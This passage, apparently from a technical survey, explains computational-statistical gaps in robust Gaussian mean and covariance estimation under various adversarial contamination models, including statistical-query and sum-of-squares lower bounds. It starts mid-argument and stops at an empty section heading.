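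A wider interval helps the adversary, since moving a point further changes the mean by more. But the density can't be negative, so p must stay smaller than the Gaussian density out to ±C. This limits C to about √log(1/δ), which is the source of the √log(1/ε) factor in the final error. Diakonikolas and colleagues expand p in Legendre polynomials, which are orthogonal on an interval, and show that m moments can be matched with a corruption of at most order δm²/√log(1/δ). An adversary who can corrupt an ε fraction of the data can therefore hide a mean shift of order ε√log(1/ε)/m².

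The result concerns total-variation contamination because p is negative in places, so the adversary has to remove points as well as add them. Let c be a constant between 0 and ½. Any SQ algorithm that estimates the mean to within O(ε·log(1/ε)^(1/2−c)) must make at least d^Ω(log(1/ε)^(c/2)) queries, or make a query with tolerance as fine as d^(−Ω(log(1/ε)^(c/2))). Setting c = 0 would give the spectral filter's error, but the lower bound on queries would be only polynomial in d. Setting c = ½ gives the optimal error O(ε) and a query bound of d^Ω(log(1/ε)^(1/4)). Therefore, no SQ algorithm can improve on the filter by any fixed power of log(1/ε) in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

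For a fixed ε, the exponent of d is fixed, so the bound is only polynomial in d. The bound exceeds every polynomial only when ε shrinks as d grows, and even then the exponent grows extremely slowly. The fourth root of log(1/ε) is about 1.5 when one point in a hundred is bad and still below 2 when one in a million is. The exponent also contains an unknown constant. The theorem describes how the bound grows as ε tends to zero and does not rule out a practical method at ε = 0.01. Explicit constructions are more informative at such a value. The cubic above matches three moments, so by the general theorem an SQ algorithm that detects the shift of 0.028 with a feasible number of queries needs a sample size that grows roughly as d² or faster.

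### A slower algorithm that reaches the optimum

The same 2017 paper contains an SQ algorithm with error O(ε), which shows that the lower bound has roughly the right form. The algorithm relies on the fact that, in one dimension, if the moments of an ε-corrupted Gaussian approximately match those of N(0, 1) up to an order proportional to √log(1/ε), then the Gaussian's mean before corruption is within O(ε) of zero.

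The proof uses a slow sine wave, sin(ωx), whose average is zero under a Gaussian with mean zero and positive when the mean is shifted. Corruption can change the average of a bounded function by only O(ε), so if the mean has moved by a large multiple of ε, the average stays positive for a suitable ω. A Taylor polynomial approximates the sine, and the average of a polynomial depends only on moments. If the moments agree with those of the mean-zero Gaussian, the average must be close to zero, which is a contradiction. The number of terms the polynomial needs is determined by the requirement that the approximation hold out to about √log(1/ε), the range within which the adversary deletes clean points.

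The algorithm works as follows.

1. Run the spectral filter to find the mean to within O(ε√log(1/ε)), and move the origin there.
2. Query all entries of the moment tensors, in Hermite form, up to order 2⌈√log(1/ε)⌉.
3. If a tensor is too far from its Gaussian value, use its entries as the coefficients of a polynomial. Too many points must then have extreme values of this polynomial, so reject those beyond a threshold and return to step 2.
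4. Once every tensor passes, find the few directions in which the moments still differ noticeably from Gaussian ones. In all the perpendicular directions, the one-dimensional fact guarantees that the mean is close enough to zero.
5. In the small subspace that remains, use the slow estimator based on medians along many directions.

Steps 2 and 3 generalise the spectral filter, which uses only the tensor of order 2. Step 5 takes time exponential in the dimension of the subspace, which depends on ε but not on d. The total running time and number of samples are d^O(√log(1/ε)) for fixed ε.

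| Corrupted fraction ε | Filter's error, ε√log(1/ε) | Ratio to the optimum, √log(1/ε) | Exponent in the lower bound, log(1/ε)^(1/4) | Highest moment the slow algorithm uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00030 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000037 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 8 |

The table omits constant factors. The gap in error is small in practice, since at ε = 0.01 the filter's extra error is about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Removing it this way would take far too much computation to be practical. With d = 10,000, the tensor of order 6 has 10²⁴ entries. The part of the running time that does not depend on d is 2^(log(1/ε)^O(√log(1/ε))). If we drop constants here too, this is about 10⁸ at ε = 0.01 and about 10²⁵⁴ at ε = 0.0001.

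The exponent is also smaller in the lower bound, log(1/ε)^(1/4), than in the algorithm, √log(1/ε). The lower bound uses a shift of order ε that cannot be detected from log(1/ε)^(1/4) moments, while the algorithm checks quadratically more moments.

### What a count of queries leaves out

The number and tolerance of queries are imperfect stand-ins for time and samples, and they can mislead in both directions.

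The SQ model sometimes makes a problem look harder than it is. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* gives the example of detecting a hidden solution behind random constraints (planted constraint satisfaction), where SQ algorithms need quadratically more constraints than the best known polynomial-time methods. The survey attributes such discrepancies to spectral methods, which need more samples through the oracle than with direct access to the data. If every entry of a d × d matrix has an error of size τ, an adversarial oracle can align the errors so that they change the largest eigenvalue by dτ, while independent random errors of the same size would change it by only about √d·τ. The survey therefore considers SQ bounds reliable for determining whether a polynomial number of samples is enough in learning problems, but less reliable for determining the exact number of samples at which a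 problem becomes easy.

In the other direction, the model does not count computation between queries. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* requires the algorithm to run in polynomial time and each query to be a function computable in polynomial time, but the lower-bound proofs drop both conditions. A bound that holds for algorithms with unlimited computation between queries also holds for realistic ones, so dropping the conditions does not weaken the result for the Gaussian mean.

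The absence of a statistical query lower bound does not imply that a problem is computationally easy. *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (Brennan, Bresler and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a whole random graph is treated as one data point, and the query function equals 1 if the graph contains a clique of a given size and 0 otherwise. For any size well above log n, where n is the number of vertices, this single query detects a planted clique, even at very coarse tolerance. The entire difficulty of the problem lies in evaluating the function, and the model does not count that computation.

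The bounded-moment task that Hopkins and Li discuss is a less artificial example. It has low statistical query (SQ) complexity, and the only slow step is processing the answers to the queries. Low SQ complexity is therefore not evidence that a task is computationally easy.

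## How much depends on what the adversary may change

The lower bound for a Gaussian mean assumes an adversary who can remove good points as well as add bad ones. If the adversary can only add points, a polynomial-time algorithm reaches the optimal error O(ε), so this gap disappears. Other gaps remain, and some recent work finds large ones even when the adversary can only remove points.

### How removal helps to disguise the mean

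Suppose ε = 0.01 and the adversary wants to move the average along a direction v as far as it can while keeping the variance at 1, so that the spectral filter detects nothing.

Suppose the adversary can only add points. If the added points lie on average m standard deviations from the true mean, they contribute at least ε(1−ε)m² to the variance, and the clean points contribute 1−ε. The total can stay at 1 only if m is at most about 1, so the average moves by no more than about ε, or 0.010.

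Now suppose the adversary can also remove points. It deletes the top 1% of the clean points along v, which lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. This lowers the average by 0.027 and the mean square by 0.072. It then adds the same number of points 2.68 standard deviations below the mean, which lowers the average by another 0.027 and brings the mean square back to 1. In total, the average moves by 0.053, about five times as far as with additions alone, and the variance changes by only 0.3%.

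So the deletions offset the variance that the added points contribute, and both shift the average in the same direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the two kinds of noise as colluding. This crude swap still leaves the third moment wrong. The polynomial construction from the previous section corrects it but reduces the hidden shift to 0.028.

### Reaching the optimal error when points are only added

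If the adversary can only add points, shifting the mean by much more than ε always raises the variance in some direction by much more than ε. It is still hard to decide which points to remove, because the bad points may lie about √log(1/ε) from the mean, where there are also clean points, and a filter that cuts along one direction would remove too many of the clean ones. The spectral filter therefore ignores any excess variance below order ε log(1/ε), so its error is too large even against this weaker adversary.

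Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, avoid this problem by examining about log(1/ε) perpendicular directions at once. A clean point may be far out in one direction, but it is very unlikely to be far out in many of them together. If that many directions have variance above 1 + Cε, for a suitable constant C, the algorithm projects the data onto all of them and removes the points whose projections are too long, most of which are bad. Otherwise, there are only a few high-variance directions, and the ordinary average is already accurate to O(ε) in all the others. In those few, the algorithm can use the slow method based on medians along many directions, because a running time exponential in about log(1/ε) dimensions is only polynomial in 1/ε.

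The algorithm works even if the adversary inspects the clean points before choosing what to add. Its error can be made close to √π·ε (about 1.77ε), while no algorithm can guarantee less than about 1.25ε. The original analysis required around d⁶/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to about d/ε², with a running time nearly proportional to the size of the dataset. For this task, an adversary who only adds points therefore creates no gap in error or samples beyond constant and logarithmic factors.

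The error in estimating a covariance matrix behaves similarly when measured in spectral norm, which is the error in the variance along the worst direction. Under total-variation contamination, no polynomial-time statistical query (SQ) algorithm can improve on an error of ε log(1/ε) by a fixed power of the logarithm. If the adversary can only add points, a known algorithm reaches error O(ε) in time that is polynomial in d but somewhat worse than polynomial in 1/ε.

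### Sparse means

A gap in the number of samples needed can remain even when the adversary may only add points, because the adversary doesn't need to fool tests that can use any polynomial amount of data. The added points may distort the data substantially, as long as a fast algorithm needs many samples to detect the distortion.

Suppose, for example, that we want to estimate a sparse mean μ that has length 1 and is spread evenly over s = 1,000 of d = 10 million coordinates, so each nonzero coordinate is about 0.032. On clean data, roughly 30,000 points are enough to find these coordinates by averaging each coordinate separately and keeping the large averages.

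An adversary who controls 10% of the data can cancel all these averages. It places its points in a cluster centred at −9μ, with the same spread as the clean data. Along the direction of μ the data then follow the mixture

0.9·N(1, 1) + 0.1·N(−9, 1),

whose mean is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The coordinate averages now contain no information about μ. A single bad point is also hard to recognise. It is shifted by only 0.28 standard deviations in each affected coordinate, and its squared length is larger by about 80, while squared lengths vary by about 4,500 from point to point.

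The cluster raises the variance along μ from 1 to 10. If the algorithm had many more than d samples, the leading eigenvector would reveal this direction. With far fewer than d, sampling noise in the other coordinates dominates the largest eigenvalues. An exhaustive search over sets of 1,000 coordinates would still find the direction from about s log d points, but there are far too many sets to try.

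A fast method can use the entries of the covariance matrix instead. The excess variance of 9 is spread over s² entries, each of which changes by 9/s = 0.009. By a rough calculation, detecting changes that small among all pairs of coordinates takes about 700,000 points. With the poison, the evidence lies in s² covariances of size proportional to 1/s rather than in s averages of size 1/√s, so the number of points required is proportional to s² rather than s.

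Diakonikolas and colleagues prove the corresponding SQ lower bound with this kind of mixture. For any constant c between 0 and 1, suppose d is at least 8s² and the corrupted fraction is s^(−c/4). An SQ algorithm that estimates a mean of length 1 to within ½ must either make d^Ω(c·s^c) queries or make at least one query with a tolerance of about s^(−(1−3c/2)). Simulating that query takes about s^(2−3c) samples.

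The theorem is asymptotic and proves little at practical sizes. Keeping the corrupted fraction at or below 10% requires s ≥ 10^(4/c). The bound exceeds s only when c is below 1/3, so s would have to be above 10¹².

Known algorithms match the predicted growth. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches the optimal error O(ε) from about s² log d/ε² samples. Its filter looks for the s² entries of the covariance matrix that differ most from the identity, because finding the sparse direction with the greatest variance is computationally hard. These entries don't have to form the pattern that a single sparse direction would produce, which makes the search easy but lets in more noise. Each entry has a sampling error of up to about √(log d/N), and s² of them together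 can contribute s√(log d/N). For this to be below ε, N must be at least s² log d/ε².

Corruption alone causes the gap here, but not in every sparse problem. There is evidence that fast algorithms for sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a sparse direction of unusually high variance, need about s² samples even when no point is corrupted.

### Covariance matrices

Robustly estimating a covariance matrix takes about d samples in principle but about d² with fast methods, and this gap also remains when the adversary can only add data. The hard case is the three-part mixture from the earlier example, where 5% of the data is poison and the adversary removes nothing.

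The SQ theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues applies to algorithms that estimate the variance in every direction to within a factor of 2. For any constant c below 1/6, such an algorithm must either make 2^Ω(d^(c/3)) queries or ask one with a tolerance of about d^(−(1−5c/2)), which corresponds to d^(2−5c) samples. The theorem sets the corrupted fraction ε at c/ln d, which appears to be a slip. The proof requires the mixture's chi-squared divergence from a Gaussian to be at most about d^c, and the bound on that divergence grows like e^(0.8/ε), so ε must be at least about 0.8/(c ln d). Any fixed ε satisfies this once d is large enough, so the conclusion that the required number of samples is nearly quadratic in d still holds.

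A fast algorithm in *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) matches this growth, with about d²/ε² samples.

The width of such gaps also depends on the amount of corruption, ε. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) studies a related task, estimating a d-dimensional mean when the covariance is unknown and the error in each direction is measured in standard deviations. About d samples suffice in principle. Earlier fast methods needed about εd², and the paper proves a lower bound of about ε²d² for certain families of fast algorithms. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the lower bound is 250,000, well above d. At ε = 0.01 it is 10,000, which equals d, so the bound no longer shows a gap.

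### Points that go missing

Removal alone can also create a gap. Under realizable contamination, the adversary chooses, for each value x, a probability between 0 and ε that a point with that value goes missing. The statistician sees that a point is missing but not what its value was. Unlike a total-variation adversary, this one cannot remove every point in the tails, because at least a fraction 1−ε of the points survives at each value. The error can therefore shrink to zero as the sample grows, even if ε is above ½.

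The ratio of the densities of N(0, 1) and N(δ, 1) changes gradually with x, so an adversary who thins out the data can cancel the difference wherever |x| is below about B = ln(1/(1−ε))/δ. Only points beyond B help distinguish the two means, and they become exponentially rare as B² grows. A slow algorithm can search for them along every direction in a net, and needs about d·e^(B²) samples, up to constants, including those in the exponent.

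A fast algorithm has to use moments instead, and the adversary can match B² of them, up to a logarithmic factor, so the hidden-direction argument applies. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* proves that an SQ algorithm must either make a number of queries exponential in a power of d or use a tolerance that corresponds to roughly d^(B²) samples, again leaving out constants and logarithms in the exponent. The paper also gives an algorithm with nearly this sample size. Its running time is polynomial in d and N, times a factor that depends only on ε and δ and is doubly exponential in B².

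With ε = 0.1 and a target error of δ = 0.05, B² is about 4.4. For d = 10,000, the formulas give a little under a million samples in principle and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for fast methods. These figures show how different the two rates are, but they aren't usable thresholds, because the exponent in the theorem itself contains a factor of 1/16 and an unspecified small constant.

Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, study the same adversary and extend the results to data in which only some coordinates of a point go missing. They find a polynomial-time sum-of-squares algorithm for the mean with nearly the sample size of the lower bound. They also treat two other tasks. For a fixed ε and a target error δ, the approximate sample sizes are:

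| Task | In principle | Fast methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | d·e^(1/δ²) | d^(1/δ²) |
| Covariance, relative spectral norm | d·e^(1/δ) | d^(1/δ) |
| Linear regression | d·e^(1/δ²) | nearly the same |

The two papers disagree about the first entry, though the gap is large either way. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* gives a sum of d/δ² and an exponential term, while Verchand and colleagues give a product. The product is probably right, because Verchand and colleagues prove a lower bound of that form, and the slow algorithm that the other paper analyses in full also uses that many samples.

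For mean estimation, both papers support the gap with lower bounds for SQ algorithms, low-degree tests, tests that compare a polynomial with a threshold, and sum-of-squares programs. The evidence is broad, but it all comes from the same hidden-direction construction. Regression has no comparable gap, even though the chance that an observation goes missing may depend on both the predictors and the response. When ε is small, minimising a simple convex function achieves an error within a log log factor of the best possible.

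### How far the estimate moves

*Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) keeps a strong adversary, which sees the clean sample and replaces any εN points. It measures harm by empirical sensitivity, the largest distance the adversary can move the estimate from its value on the clean sample, instead of the usual distance from μ. The estimator must also have an error of order √(d/N) on clean data, which rules out estimators that achieve zero sensitivity by ignoring the data.

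The two measures can differ a lot. If the adversary changes one point in a one-dimensional sample of N points, the median moves by only about 1/N, while the usual robustness guarantee gives a bound of about 1/√N.

Any accurate estimator for a Gaussian mean has an empirical sensitivity of at least order ε + √(εd/N). The second term appears even if the adversary only replaces εN random points with fresh clean ones. This is because the sample can be divided into 1/ε blocks of εN points each, which together account for all of the estimate's variance of about d/N. Replacing a typical block therefore changes the estimate by at least about √(εd/N).

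*Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimator that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors after a small modification, but the estimator is too slow to use. The paper's polynomial-time version has sensitivity ε + √(ε√(d/N)). The second term is the geometric mean of ε and the sampling error √(d/N), so it exceeds the first only while N is below d/ε². With d = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and a million samples, ignoring constants, the slow method's sensitivity is about 0.02 and the fast method's is about 0.04. Both are smaller than the sampling error of 0.1. The gap between the methods closes at 100 million samples, when N reaches d/ε².

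The evidence for this gap is weaker than for the others. Chen and colleagues prove a low-degree lower bound that matches their fast rate, but only for the narrower task of recovering the average of the clean sample. They need that average for private estimation, where changing one person's data must barely affect the output. Iverson and colleagues point out that another accurate estimator might be less sensitive without tracking the sample average, and they leave open whether a fast one exists.

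### Someone who can only insert examples

Additive contamination best matches an attacker who can insert examples into a training set but cannot change the rest. It is safer to assume that the adversary inspects the clean points first, since an attacker may be able to see much of the data. An adversary who can replace points of its choice, as in the work on empirical sensitivity, is more powerful than one who can only add them. Realizable contamination models an adversary who can suppress examples but not add any.

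If the training set has a fixed size, inserted examples displace clean ones, but that alone does not give the attacker total-variation powers, because the attacker may not control which clean examples are lost. For classification, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) distinguishes malicious noise, where the examples to corrupt are chosen at random, from nasty noise, where the adversary chooses them. Random displacement resembles malicious noise, and the clean examples that remain are still a fair sample. An attacker who could get particular examples taken down would be closer to the nasty case.

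For a Gaussian mean with known covariance, an adversary who can only add examples therefore cannot exploit the √log(1/ε) gap, but can still exploit the sample gaps for sparse means and covariance matrices. An algorithm can lose some of the benefit of this restriction by discarding too many clean points, because trimming a fraction ε of them from the tails has the same effect as letting the adversary remove them. The 2017 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues limits the fraction of clean points it discards to order ε/log(1/ε), since its guarantee fails if that fraction reaches ε.

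## Sum-of-squares lower bounds

Most of the evidence so far for these gaps concerns statistical query (SQ) algorithms, but some of the strongest robust estimators do not fit that model because they solve sum-of-squares (SoS) programs, whose constraints refer to individual samples. According to *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, SoS methods work well on partly adversarial data, where low-degree polynomials seem less useful. For example, *Improved Robust Estimation for Erdős-Rényi Graphs* (2025) uses SoS both to design a robust estimator for random graphs and to prove that it works. SoS would be the natural candidate for a general method that finds a hidden direction with fewer samples than the spectral method, if such a method exists.

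### Averages over solutions that may not exist

An SoS program starts from a system of polynomial constraints. In the hidden-direction problem, the unknown is the direction v, and the constraints say that the data follow the distribution A along v. In their 2024 paper on SoS, Diakonikolas and colleagues write this as follows:

- For each coordinate, vᵢ² = 1/d. Every coordinate of v is then 1/√d or −1/√d, and v has length 1.
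- For each j up to some degree D, the average of hⱼ(x·v) over the data points x differs from its average under A by at most about 1/√N. Here hⱼ is the j-th Hermite polynomial.

Checking all 2^d possible directions would take far too long, so the program searches for something weaker, called a pseudo-expectation. A pseudo-expectation assigns a number Ẽ[p] to every polynomial p of degree at most D in the coordinates of v. Like an average of p over random solutions v, it must be linear, assign 1 to the constant 1, respect the constraints, and never assign a negative number to the square of a polynomial.

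If a solution v exists, the rule Ẽ[p] = p(v) meets all these conditions. So if no pseudo-expectation exists, there is no solution, and the program has refuted the existence of a hidden direction. But a pseudo-expectation can exist even when no solution does.

For example, if a, b and c are each 1 or −1, then a + b + c cannot be 0, because the sum of three odd numbers is odd. A degree-2 program does not refute the constraint a + b + c = 0, however. Let Ẽ assign 0 to a, b and c, and −½ to each of the products ab, ac and bc. Then Ẽ[(a + b + c)²] = 3 − 3 = 0, as the constraint requires, and Ẽ[p²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial p of degree 1.

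A degree-4 program also requires Ẽ[p²] ≥ 0 for the polynomial p = 1 + ab + ac + bc. For any three signs, p² = 4p, so Ẽ[p²] would be 4(1 − 3/2) = −2. The constraints fix the pseudo-expectations of ab, ac and bc, so degree 4 refutes the system.

One can check the condition on squares using the moment matrix M. Its rows and columns correspond to the products of variables up to degree D/2, and each entry is the pseudo-expectation of the row's product times the column's. If a polynomial p of degree at most D/2 has coefficient vector v, then Ẽ[p²] = vᵀMv, so the condition holds exactly when M is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. In the example, the part of M for a, b and c has 1 on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are 0, 3/2 and 3/2.

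Semidefinite programming can search for such a matrix efficiently. When none exists, it can produce an SoS proof, which derives a contradiction from the constraints using only sums of squares.

The program's size and solving time rise steeply with the degree D. The moment matrix has roughly d^(D/2) rows, and solving the program takes time d^O(D). With d = 10,000, the matrix has about 10,000 rows at degree 2, 50 million at degree 4 and over 160 billion at degree 6.

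### The 2024 theorem

Suppose the data are N points from a pure Gaussian N(0, I), so there is no direction along which they follow A. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of points an SoS program needs to refute the existence of such a direction. The bound holds for any A that matches the standard Gaussian in its first k−1 moments and meets two mild conditions. For any η between 0 and 1, if N is below d^((1−η)k/2) and d is large enough, then with high probability SoS programs of degree up to roughly √(η log d / log log d) fail to refute it.

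One of the mild conditions limits how fast the higher moments of A can grow. The other requires that no low-degree polynomial have a much smaller mean square under A than under the Gaussian. The second condition excludes distributions on a few points, because some low-degree polynomial is zero at all of those points. Lattice algorithms can handle such distributions.

The sample bound is nearly tight, since the spectral method finds v efficiently from about d^(k/2) samples and η can be arbitrarily small. As noted earlier, for one specially chosen A, a threshold test of degree about log d needs far fewer samples. This test doesn't contradict the theorem, because evaluating it can take time d^O(log d), which is longer than the SoS programs covered by the theorem take.

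For the special case where A takes the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, an earlier SoS lower bound was about d^(3/2) samples, while the spectral method needs about d². The newer theorem closes this kind of gap in the exponent for smooth A. It is also the first SoS lower bound for the general problem to cover degrees that grow with d, so any SoS program of higher degree than it covers takes more than polynomial time.

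But √(log d / log log d) grows extremely slowly. Ignoring constants, it is about 2 for d = 10,000 and about 6 for d = 10^100. The full theorem also requires an explicit inequality between d, D and η, which for D = 2 holds only if d is above 10^100,000. The theorem therefore describes how the requirement grows, but it does not apply to any dataset that could exist.

### How the proof builds a false solution

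To show that a sum-of-squares program fails, one must construct a pseudo-expectation for data that contain no hidden direction. The proof uses pseudo-calibration, which Barak and colleagues introduced in 2016 for the planted clique problem. This method builds the pseudo-expectation to match what one would see if the data did contain a hidden direction.

Imagine choosing v at random and then drawing N points that follow A along v. The product v₁v₂ is then correlated with various polynomials in the data. Pseudo-calibration takes as Ẽ[v₁v₂] the low-degree polynomial in the data that would have the same correlations if the data were pure Gaussian. In symbols, for every low-degree polynomial t,

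E_Gaussian[t(x)·Ẽ[v₁v₂]] = E_hidden[t(x)·v₁v₂].

The same rule determines Ẽ for every other product of coordinates. With these values, Ẽ satisfies the constraints, at least approximately, but the condition on squares still needs a proof.

The simplest case shows what such a false solution looks like. Suppose k = 4, and let λ be the difference between the fourth moment of A and that of a Gaussian. To leading order, the formula in the 2024 paper gives

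Ẽ[v₁v₂] ≈ λ/(2d³) · Σ x₁x₂(‖x‖² − d),

where the sum is over all N data points. The spectral method for k = 4 computes exactly this sum in its weighted covariance matrix. So the false solution consists of chance patterns that the spectral method would pick up in pure noise.

A rough calculation also shows when the construction stops working. The matrix with entries d·Ẽ[vᵢvⱼ] has 1s on the diagonal and random numbers of size about λ√(N/2d³) elsewhere. If these random entries were independent, they would shift the eigenvalues by at most about √2·λ√N/d. The matrix therefore has no negative eigenvalues while N is well below d²/λ², and the spectral method begins to work at roughly N = d²/λ².

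The full moment matrix is harder because it includes products of up to D coordinates. *Randomstrasse101* (2026), a collection of open problems, describes checking positivity as the hardest step in arguments of this kind. The usual tool is graph matrices. Each term of the moment matrix corresponds to a small graph, with one type of vertex for coordinates, another for samples, and an edge wherever the term uses a coordinate of a sample. Terms whose graphs have the same shape make up one graph matrix. Up to logarithmic factors, its largest possible eigenvalue depends on the number of vertices in the graph and the smallest number of vertices whose removal separates the row's coordinates from the column's.

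Diakonikolas and colleagues cut each graph at the smallest set of coordinate vertices that separates the two sides. This gives an approximate factorisation M ≈ LQLᵀ, where L and Lᵀ contain the outer pieces and Q contains the middle ones. If Q is positive semidefinite, so is LQLᵀ.

In earlier proofs of this type, the main part of Q did not depend on the data. Here, many terms that do depend on the data are equally large, so they can't be treated as small errors. For k = 4, one such term links two coordinates to two others through a single sample, and its size is about 1 for any N between d and d².

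The authors found that these terms multiply according to a fairly simple algebra. This lets them replace matrices with d^Θ(D) rows by matrices with at most D + 1 rows. The (i, j) entry of the most important small matrix is a sum of averages of single Hermite polynomials:

(1/√(i!j!)) · Σᵤ C(i,u)·C(j,u)·u!·E_A[h_(i+j−2u)],

where C(i,u) is the number of ways to choose u things from i. By a standard identity, the same sum without the averages and the square root equals the product hᵢhⱼ. For i = j = 1, the identity is x² = (x² − 1) + 1. The entry is therefore E_A[hᵢhⱼ]/√(i!j!).

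A matrix of this form can't have a negative eigenvalue. Multiplying it on both sides by a vector of coefficients gives the average of a squared polynomial under A, which is nonnegative because A is a probability distribution. The theorem's second condition keeps this average from getting too close to zero. The rest of the proof extends the argument to products of several such terms and shows that all other terms shrink like a power of 1/d when N is below d^((1−η)k/2).

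### What follows for robust estimation

The theorem gives lower bounds for several robust problems, each with its own A. In most of them, the majority of the data is clean, but in list-decodable mean estimation only a fraction α < 1/2 comes from a Gaussian N(μ, I) and the rest is arbitrary. No single estimate can be reliable, because the adversary can add clusters that look exactly like the clean one. The algorithm therefore returns a short list of candidates, usually O(1/α) of them, and succeeds if at least one is close to μ.

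The table gives the sample sizes from the 2024 paper, leaving out constants and factors that depend on ε or α.

| Task | Adversary | Error | Samples in principle | Samples for SoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance at most 1 in every direction | adds points | √ε | d | d^(2(1−η)) |
| Mean, covariance I | adds and removes | ε√log(1/ε)/k² | d | d^(k(1−η)/2) |
| Covariance, within a constant factor | adds points | constant | d | d^(2(1−η)) |
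| Covariance, additive error in the worst direction | adds and removes | ε log(1/ε)/k⁴ | d | d^(k(1−η)/2) |
| List-decodable mean | adds points | α^(−1/k) | d | d^(k(1−η)/2) |

Statistical query bounds had already suggested all these gaps.

The constants matter for the first row. The clean data are Gaussian with covariance unknown to the estimator, and the smallest achievable error is of order ε. The hard example shifts the mean by √(ε/10,001), or about 0.01√ε. At ε = 0.01 the shift is 0.001, a tenth of ε, so no estimator could detect it reliably, whatever its running time. The example begins to show a gap for estimation only when ε is well below 1/10,000.

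In the second row, k can't be arbitrarily large for a given ε. The paper's corollary sets k at about √log(1/ε), but the hidden shift would then be smaller than ε by a factor of √log(1/ε). That value appears to be a slip, since the construction behind the corollary matches about log(1/ε)^(1/4) moments, which gives a shift of order ε. At ε = 0.01, the earlier cubic construction matches three moments, so SoS programs of the degrees covered need nearly d² samples to rule out its shift of 0.028.

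For estimating covariance to within a constant factor, the hard instance is the three-part mixture from the earlier example, with 5% of the data corrupted. The SQ bound weakens as the mixture's chi-squared divergence from a Gaussian grows, whereas the SoS theorem places conditions on the moments of A. The SoS theorem applies even when the corrupted fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/log d, and its exponent stays close to 2.

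In list-decodable estimation, more samples allow a smaller error. With α = 0.01, the values of α^(−1/k) for k = 2, 3 and 4 are 10, 4.6 and 3.2. Each increase of k by 1 multiplies the required sample size by about √d, which is 100 when d = 10,000. In principle, about d samples are enough for an error of order log(1/α).

A longer list makes greater accuracy possible. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that for any target error δ, some list of at most exp(O(log²(1/α)/δ²)) candidates contains one within δ of μ. If the constant in the exponent is taken to be 1, this is about 200 candidates for α = 0.1 and δ = 1, and more than a billion for δ = ½. For a list of length L, the paper's algorithm needs d^O(log L) samples, plus a term that is doubly exponential in log L. The algorithm therefore needs much more data to be more accurate, as the lower bound suggests.

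### Refuting, detecting and estimating

In the theorem, the program receives a clean Gaussian sample but can't rule out that it is a corrupted sample with a hidden direction. This limits the accuracy that an SoS proof can guarantee for an estimator. In robust mean estimation, the hidden direction v corresponds to a true mean of δv. The false solution assigns δ² to the squared length of that mean, so no SoS proof of the same degree, from the same constraints, can show that the true mean is less than δ away from 0. Researchers usually analyse SoS estimators by giving a proof of this kind.

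An estimator could still be accurate without such a proof. Detection, or finding out whether a direction is present, only requires telling typical corrupted samples from typical clean ones. Refutation is harder because it requires a proof about the particular sample. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* warns that an SoS lower bound for refutation does not necessarily imply that detection is hard, and that SoS performs worse than simpler methods on some problems because it is designed for the harder task of refutation. The survey also describes the local statistics hierarchy, a modified family of programs that targets detection directly.

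For the hidden direction, the proof of the SoS lower bound also gives a lower bound for detection by low-degree polynomials. Pseudo-calibration does not automatically set Ẽ[1] to 1, so the proof must show that it is close to 1. This amounts to showing that no low-degree polynomial has an average that differs much between clean and corrupted data, compared with its standard deviation. SoS bounds proved by pseudo-calibration are in this sense at least as strong as low-degree bounds. The low-degree bound here also implies SQ bounds, through the near-equivalence that Brennan and colleagues established.

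*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) describes a conjecture in the other direction, the pseudo-calibration conjecture, which states that for a suitable class of problems, SoS fails whenever low-degree polynomials have vanishing advantage. A proof would make long positivity arguments unnecessary for those problems.

### Limits of the degree and the program

Low-degree bounds for the hidden direction cover much higher degrees than the SoS theorem. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* gives one that holds up to degree about d^c for a small constant c. The 2025 paper on threshold tests by Diakonikolas and colleagues also reaches a degree that is a power of d. The 2024 theorem does not rule out an SoS program of degree log d, which would run in time d^O(log d), slow but far from exponential.

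*Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* (Mosievskiy and Reyzin, 2026) extends the SoS lower bounds for planted clique to several disjoint cliques in a random graph with n vertices. If the total size of the cliques is well below √n, SoS programs of degree up to a constant times log n can't prove that they are absent, even when each would be far larger than any clique the graph contains.

Each SoS bound also applies to only one formulation of the problem. The program in the 2024 theorem omits the variables that many robust estimators use to mark each sample as clean or corrupted. Diakonikolas and colleagues expect that adding them would make little difference, but their proof doesn't cover that case. The constraint vᵢ² = 1/d, by contrast, strengthens the result, because the program fails even with this extra information about v.

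Other algorithms also do better than SoS on some problems. The lattice algorithms do so for discrete A, and *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gives an algorithm that refutes certain systems of n-variable equations in time 2^O(n/log n), where SoS needs 2^Ω(n).

### Exact results for low degrees

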